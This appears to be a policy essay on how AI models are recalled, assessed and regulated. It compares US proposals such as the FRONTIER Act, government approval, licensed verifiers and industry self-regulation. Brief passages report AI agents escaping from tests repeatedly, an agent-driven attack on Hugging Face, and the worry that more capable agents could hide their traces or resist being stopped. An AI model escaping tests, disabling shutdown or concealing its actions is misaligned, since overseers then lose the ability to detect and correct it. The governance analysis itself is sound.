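When a company hosts its own model, a recall can be faster than for any physical product. The company can restrict the model, for instance by strengthening filters, disconnecting tools or limiting access to vetted customers. It can roll the model back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Or it can withdraw the model, as the American government made Anthropic do with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. These changes reach every user, whereas about a quarter of recalled cars in the United States are never repaired.

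Restricting a model may not block the dangerous use, and rolling it back to an older version restores that version's faults. Withdrawing it cuts off every customer, including those who use it safely. None of these measures undoes what the model has already done, such as copying data or writing flawed code that is now part of someone else's software.

For an unreleased model, the equivalent of a recall is to stop running it. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some internal work on its forthcoming Astra model until it had stronger security controls, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A developer can do this quickly only if it knows which agents are running and has a way to stop them that they can't disable.

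Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A developer can delete the file from its website, and a regulator can order platforms to stop distributing it, but neither can reach copies on private computers. A carmaker can write to the registered keeper of every car it has sold, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know who has downloaded it or passed on an altered version, so it has no list of owners to warn. In practice, the remaining options are to slow further distribution and to help potential victims defend themselves. Publishing weights therefore needs more scrutiny beforehand than releasing a hosted model.

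### When the first failure could be a catastrophe

Car regulators can learn from crashes because each crash kills few people and later cars can be made safer. That method would be unacceptable for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. Yet three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws require that someone has already been harmed.

Reports can still help if smaller failures come before large ones. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and shut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so it escaped damage. Engineers at the reactor's designer warned colleagues in writing that this could happen again, but the company did not warn other plants. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators made the same mistake, and half the reactor's core melted.

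The early report existed, so the failure was in who received it and how they responded. Arnold and Llerena make a related criticism of some state AI laws, which restrict what states may share from developers' assessments of internal use. A warning about a model's hacking skills may then reach a state office that can't act on it, but not federal security agencies or other developers.

The Hugging Face attack was a warning of this kind, and it did relatively little harm. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal judgement, but one reason to take it seriously is that these agents made mistakes and left long records of their reasoning, while more capable ones might leave investigators much less to find.

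The likely amount of warning also depends on the risk. Agents that escape from tests tend to do so repeatedly, and the 80 incidents in California's complaint suggest that this risk has many precursors. If a person uses a hosted model to make a biological weapon, the provider may block a series of their requests, which it could then notice and report. If that person runs downloaded weights on a private computer, no developer sees the requests, and the first reportable incident could be the outbreak.

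## Who should check: the developer, a hired auditor or the government?

An incident report comes too late if the first incident is an outbreak, so someone has to assess the most dangerous models before they do harm. Members of Congress proposed several ways to do this in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The proposals differ on who should check the models, whether the checker can stop a release, and whether states may require more.

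### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put forward in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts them into three tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

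| | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over the past three years | Any | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over the same period | Any | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Duties added | Report on each new or substantially modified model, and on critical safety incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an auditor every year | Hire a licensed verification organisation |

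A company has to meet both financial thresholds to move up a tier. A start-up that spent $4 billion over three years but earned only $40 million would therefore stay in the bottom tier, which requires neither a safety framework nor an auditor. This loophole is smaller than the one in the state laws, where the threshold is $500 million of revenue in a single year.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. Under the state laws each developer writes its own standard, so a federal minimum would be an improvement if it is specific enough. The annual audit closely follows the one in Illinois, and the auditor checks only whether the company has kept to its framework. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a year-long breach could cost $365 million.

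Another flaw in the bill is that the Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers could train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and officials would have no power to respond.

### What a verification organisation would do

A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. To get a licence, the organisation submits a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it will keep up with new technology. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. The developer then gives the organisation unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those for models the developer uses only internally.

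The organisation reports at least every six months, to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer doesn't see the findings first. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the organisation then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. Officials can see the full report, which the Illinois law doesn't guarantee, and the public gets a redacted version.

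Unlike an Illinois auditor, the organisation judges whether the company's precautions are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year, and the assessor values a life at $13 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that kills a million people, the expected loss is

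0.001 × 1,000,000 × $13 million = $13 billion

and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $130 billion and the model fails. No existing test can tell those two probabilities apart, so two competent organisations could easily reach opposite conclusions. The formula also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. Benefits of $50 billion would justify about 3,800 expected deaths a year, including those of people who never used the model.

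The bill deals with change after release better than most existing rules. The developer must publish a new report when it makes a substantial modification, meaning a significant change in a model's deployment that makes a new risk assessment necessary. Examples include adding a feature, allowing customers to fine-tune the model and releasing its weights. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval for the change.

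The verification organisation also has to act even when the model hasn't changed. In the earlier example, a year after the model's release, new agent software made cyberattacks succeed more often. Once the organisation concluded that its favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the government. It must also keep monitoring the developer between reports, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. But the bill leaves the frequency of repeat tests to the organisation and future regulations.

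A verification organisation can't block a release, and the bill sets no penalty for a developer that rejects its advice. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A model whose risks outweigh its benefits could stay on sale as long as the danger was not imminent.

### Emergency orders

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls FRONTIER a visibility bill with "a big stick attached". The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without warning if there is no time to give one. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and renewing it would require new findings. Breaking an order could cost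 $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

An administration could use this power against a company it dislikes. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, but the Secretary also appoints the person who hears the case. No court may review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose its main product for six weeks before any judge considered whether the danger was real. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days but has to publish only the final ones.

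Even so, the bill would restrain the government more than current practice does. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used its power over exports to suspend two Anthropic models. Under the bill, the government could lawfully restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order, and a company could sue over any other action taken for that reason. An administration acting in bad faith could still give a different reason, such as foreign competition. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week would make abuse harder with little loss of safety, since the orders could stay in force in the meantime.

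### Would federal law replace state law?

Congress can preempt (override) state laws. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte) for uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork".

An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called it a "giveaway to the AI industry" that would block responsible state laws. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, also opposed the draft, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

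FRONTIER made both changes. It would preempt state rules only on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. But it drops the three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent.

The clause bars states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. The sponsors evidently mean this to cover existing laws, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A court might instead read "new" to mean that existing laws survive. On the sponsors' reading, California would have to stop enforcing its safety-framework rules the day the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to comply with the federal ones. Congress could close this gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement begins.

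States could still apply general laws, so California's suit against OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance could probably go ahead. California's whistleblower protections might also survive, since they aren't among the three subjects and FRONTIER contains no whistleblower protections. The mandatory evaluators proposed in Massachusetts and California would almost certainly not survive. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would halt theirs, so the federal government could protect a company by suing it and then settling cheaply.

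If several states each sent their own evaluators into the same company, it would be reasonable to preempt state laws with a federal system that was at least as strict. FRONTIER is mostly that strict for the largest developers, but it would also stop states from trying stronger checks when nobody knows which ones work.

### The other proposals in Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer take the opposite view of state law. On 19 November they released an outline of the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence), under which federal rules would be "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The planned bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that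 pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, the Republican among them, says it "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The sponsors were still asking for comments before settling the text.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating an AI bill. In September, before any text was public, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

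A duty of care is more flexible than a list of tests because it covers dangers that legislators did not foresee. But it leaves courts to decide later what a developer must do. A court would probably compare the developer with others in the industry, so if every developer tested badly, bad testing might look like reasonable care.

The senators mainly disagree over who should run the tests. Klobuchar insists that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). That role is part of the six-principle framework she set out in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

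Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is more interested in putting monitors inside companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called for a law requiring every company to have truly independent monitors who evaluate and report its risks. Targeted News Service reports that he introduced a wider package, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December.

*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes the lightest of the proposals, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The agency already sues companies that deceive consumers, so it would need little new expertise to punish false statements, but it would need much more to recognize when a company had accurately described an inadequate test.

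### When the evaluator runs out of time

Many developers want federal legislation too. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged Congress to make developers of powerful models disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release. He also criticised a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation as "too blunt". The disclosure rules he asked for would leave the testing to the developer.

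A more demanding proposal would have CAISI, the federal testing body, evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework built around this requirement. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time.

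Suppose CAISI has two teams that each take four weeks to test a model. Together they can test 26 models a year. If developers release 40 new or substantially changed models in that time, 14 will reach the public untested. The developers may not be at fault, though one that expected a bad result could try to avoid testing by releasing its model in a busy month.

American drug law once had a similar deadline. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The FDA still hadn't cleared thalidomide when doctors in Europe linked it to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In 1962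 Congress ended automatic clearance and required FDA approval.

Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market because she could restart the FDA's review period. An AI evaluator with a fixed deadline could not do this, even if the developer had sent incomplete records. The simplest remedy is to start the review period only when the evaluator has everything it asked for, and to allow one extension, with written reasons. The developer could release the model to a limited group of customers in the meantime.

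Deadlines can also distort the decisions of an agency that has the power to refuse approval. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines later had more serious safety problems than other drugs. The agency disputed some of the data, but reviewers under time pressure plausibly make more mistakes.

Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that a review isn't meaningful oversight if it has no consequences, and isn't independent if the companies under review help design it. The first point goes a little too far, since a reviewer that can't block anything can still affect customers and investors by publishing a warning, though not if the results are secret.

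### Approval, as for medicines

An approval regime reverses the default, so the developer must wait until the regulator decides. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would partly do this. The Department of Energy would test advanced models, and a developer could not release one without taking part. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, welcomes the bill as a first step. The institute objects that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally, although a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous at either stage.

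In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell also examine whether the FDA's system would suit AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which the government grants a licence based on experiments the company must carry out. They find four ways in which simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier AI badly.

A medicine is a fixed substance, but an AI product is hard to define when the company updates its model every few weeks and customers connect it to their own tools. A regulator could require pre-authorised plans for updates, as the FDA does for some medical software, but those plans work best for devices with one narrow use.

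Regulators also don't know enough about the possible harms to put probabilities on them. A drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who did not, and counts deaths or heart attacks. No comparable trial can measure the chance that a model will help someone start a pandemic.

Carpenter and Ezell's other two difficulties are that the risks can spread beyond the people who use a model, and that many companies help build and deploy it. A dangerous drug mostly harms the patients who take it, so a doctor can stop prescribing it. The victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model that carried it out. A trial with users is therefore less informative, but approval is more attractive, because the victims can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product.

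These objections are strong against copying the FDA's rules exactly but weaker against requiring permission in general, because any checker would struggle with missing pass marks and changing products. The regulator could approve a model for limited use and widen the permission as evidence accumulated. Carpenter and Ezell themselves suggest that regulators could first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

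Delays in approval harm defenders as well as developers. UK AISI estimates that defenders have four to seven months to use a closed model to find and patch flaws before attackers can download an equivalent model. A three-month wait for official approval would take up around half of that time. The regulator could reduce this loss by letting hospitals, banks and software companies use the model during the review.

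Approval also tends to favour large companies. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million per model, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on each model, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. Tiers like FRONTIER's avoid most of this problem by exempting smaller companies, but a small company with a very dangerous model would then escape the strictest checks.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. If a licence requires the developer to be able to correct or withdraw its model, nobody can lawfully publish weights. A regulator could instead assess, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, whether the model would still be acceptably safe after an attacker had fine-tuned it. Many open models would pass, though probably fewer as capabilities improve. An American approval requirement would also not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a similar model abroad, so it would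 lose some of its safety benefit while still burdening American researchers and small firms.

FRONTIER takes a milder approach to open weights. It treats publishing them as a substantial modification, so the developer must report on the risks by the time it publishes. An emergency order covers fine-tuned versions as well as the original model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and those who knowingly act with them. It would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

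Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, criticise American leaders for alternating between industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. They recommend an approach between the two, with international rules and a role for civil society. Most of the bills in Congress already fall between the two, so the harder choice is who should do the checking.

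### Licensed private verifiers

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, about the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, makes the best case for private verifiers. It argues that Congress should not simply pay CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". Experts can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have done enough to call it safe. They will have to develop the science of testing quickly and keep rebuilding it. Several competing organisations might well do that faster than one agency with civil-service pay and a yearly budget.

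But the lack of good tests is also a problem for licensing verifiers. Under FRONTIER, the Under Secretary must find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure acceptable safety. If nobody knows which tests are adequate, the Under Secretary can't honestly make that finding. The government would need much of the same expertise to license verifiers as to do the testing itself.

Competition among verifiers could also push standards down. Verifiers may use different methods, and each developer chooses its verifier, so it has a reason to choose one whose tests it expects to pass. The bill requires verifiers to disclose their funding sources and show that they are independent of the industry, but developers still pay their fees. Random assignment and payment from a central fund worked in Gujarat, and the drafters could add both to the bill without changing much else.

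FRONTIER relies heavily on the threat of verifiers losing their licences. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to report weaknesses, but also to list every conceivable one, which could bury the important warnings.

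The prospect of lawsuits gives a licensed verifier little extra reason to be careful, because it is immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Without some protection, insurers might refuse to cover a small organisation against a billion-dollar disaster, and then nobody would apply for a licence. But the immunity is too broad, because it also protects a verifier that was grossly careless. Capping verifiers' liability at a multiple of their fees would keep them solvent while still making them pay for carelessness.

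Someone also has to check the verifiers' work. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. They choose some audits because they suspect problems, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. But AI verifiers would lack the detailed standards and century of experience that financial auditors have. FRONTIER lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce earlier findings, which would help if officials used the power regularly.

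The supply of evaluators limits all of these plans. Under FRONTIER, very large developers must hire a verifier starting a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client. If no organisation qualifies, the duty never begins. If only one does, every very large developer may depend on it, and the Under Secretary would find it hard to revoke its licence. The bill requires Congress's audit office to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers, but it provides no money to train more evaluators, who could earn much more working for the developers.

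Government testing faces the same shortage of skilled people as private auditing, but it doesn't depend on the client's fees. Officials can also compare models from several companies and use classified information about attackers. Boeing's history shows the danger of an agency delegating so much that it can no longer judge the work. A sensible version of private verification would still need a government team skilled enough to repeat some of the tests.

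### A self-regulator like FINRA

The industry could also set up its own regulator. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Nearly every broker that deals with the public has to join. Members pay for FINRA, which writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it and must approve its rules.

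FINRA can hire quickly, pay more than the government and use the industry's knowledge. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in 2026 that self-regulators like FINRA end up as part of the federal administration. A federal appeals court gave this argument some support in 2024, when it ruled provisionally that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the commission had a chance to review the decision. The court's reason was that the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body. An AI self-regulator with more power would need closer government supervision.

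That is an argument against expecting self-regulation to keep the government out, but not necessarily against self-regulation. A bigger problem for self-regulation is that only a handful of companies train frontier models. While no single firm dominates a body with 3,000 members, each member of a body with six could block strict rules, or overlook a rival's failures expecting the same in return.

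The American nuclear industry is evidence that a small group of companies can sometimes police itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong common interest in safety, because another accident at any plant could have closed all the others. They also knew that a federal regulator could shut a plant that ignored the institute's advice. AI developers share some of that common interest, but they don't yet have a regulator with similar power.

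### Registration first

The least intrusive proposal is a national registry of large AI models, which Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. Developers would give the government basic information in confidence. Officials can't supervise companies or models they don't know about, and they could set up a registry without first agreeing on what is safe. It would also make later rules easier to introduce.

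FRONTIER includes a limited register. A large developer must give the government its contacts and main owners each year, and operating without a current statement costs $10,000 a day. But the register covers companies, not individual models. Adding each model's training compute, version number and whether its weights are public would make it much more useful, for instance to investigators tracing a harmful output or looking for the developer of a fine-tuned model. Legislators could be tempted to stop at a register, though a register alone involves no checking.

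### The options against the four conditions

The table shows how far each way of checking AI models would meet the four conditions for self-certification, or make up for their absence.

| Who checks | Testable standard | Change after release | Noticing failures | Cost of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, under current state laws | The developer's own framework | New report if the developer substantially modifies the model | Mostly the developer and its employees | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation |
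| A hired compliance auditor | The same framework, with a federal minimum under FRONTIER | Looks once a year | Can catch skipped tests, but not poor ones | Up to $1 million a day under FRONTIER |
| A licensed verifier under FRONTIER | Benefits must outweigh risks, by the verifier's own methods | Ongoing monitoring, with reports at least every six months and whenever a finding no longer holds | Good access, but the developer chooses the verifier | Up to $1 million a day, but nothing for rejecting advice |
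| A government tester that can't block | Official tests, perhaps secret | Only if updates also need testing | Depends on staff and deadlines | Bad publicity, if the results are public |
| A government approver | Whatever evidence the agency accepts | New approval or a pre-authorised plan | Strong before release, weaker for internal use | Loss of the market |
| An industry self-regulator | Rules written by the industry, with government approval | Can inspect at any time | Good knowledge, but few members and shared interests | Fines or expulsion |
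| Nobody, with registration only | None | None, unless each version is registered | None | A fine for failing to register |
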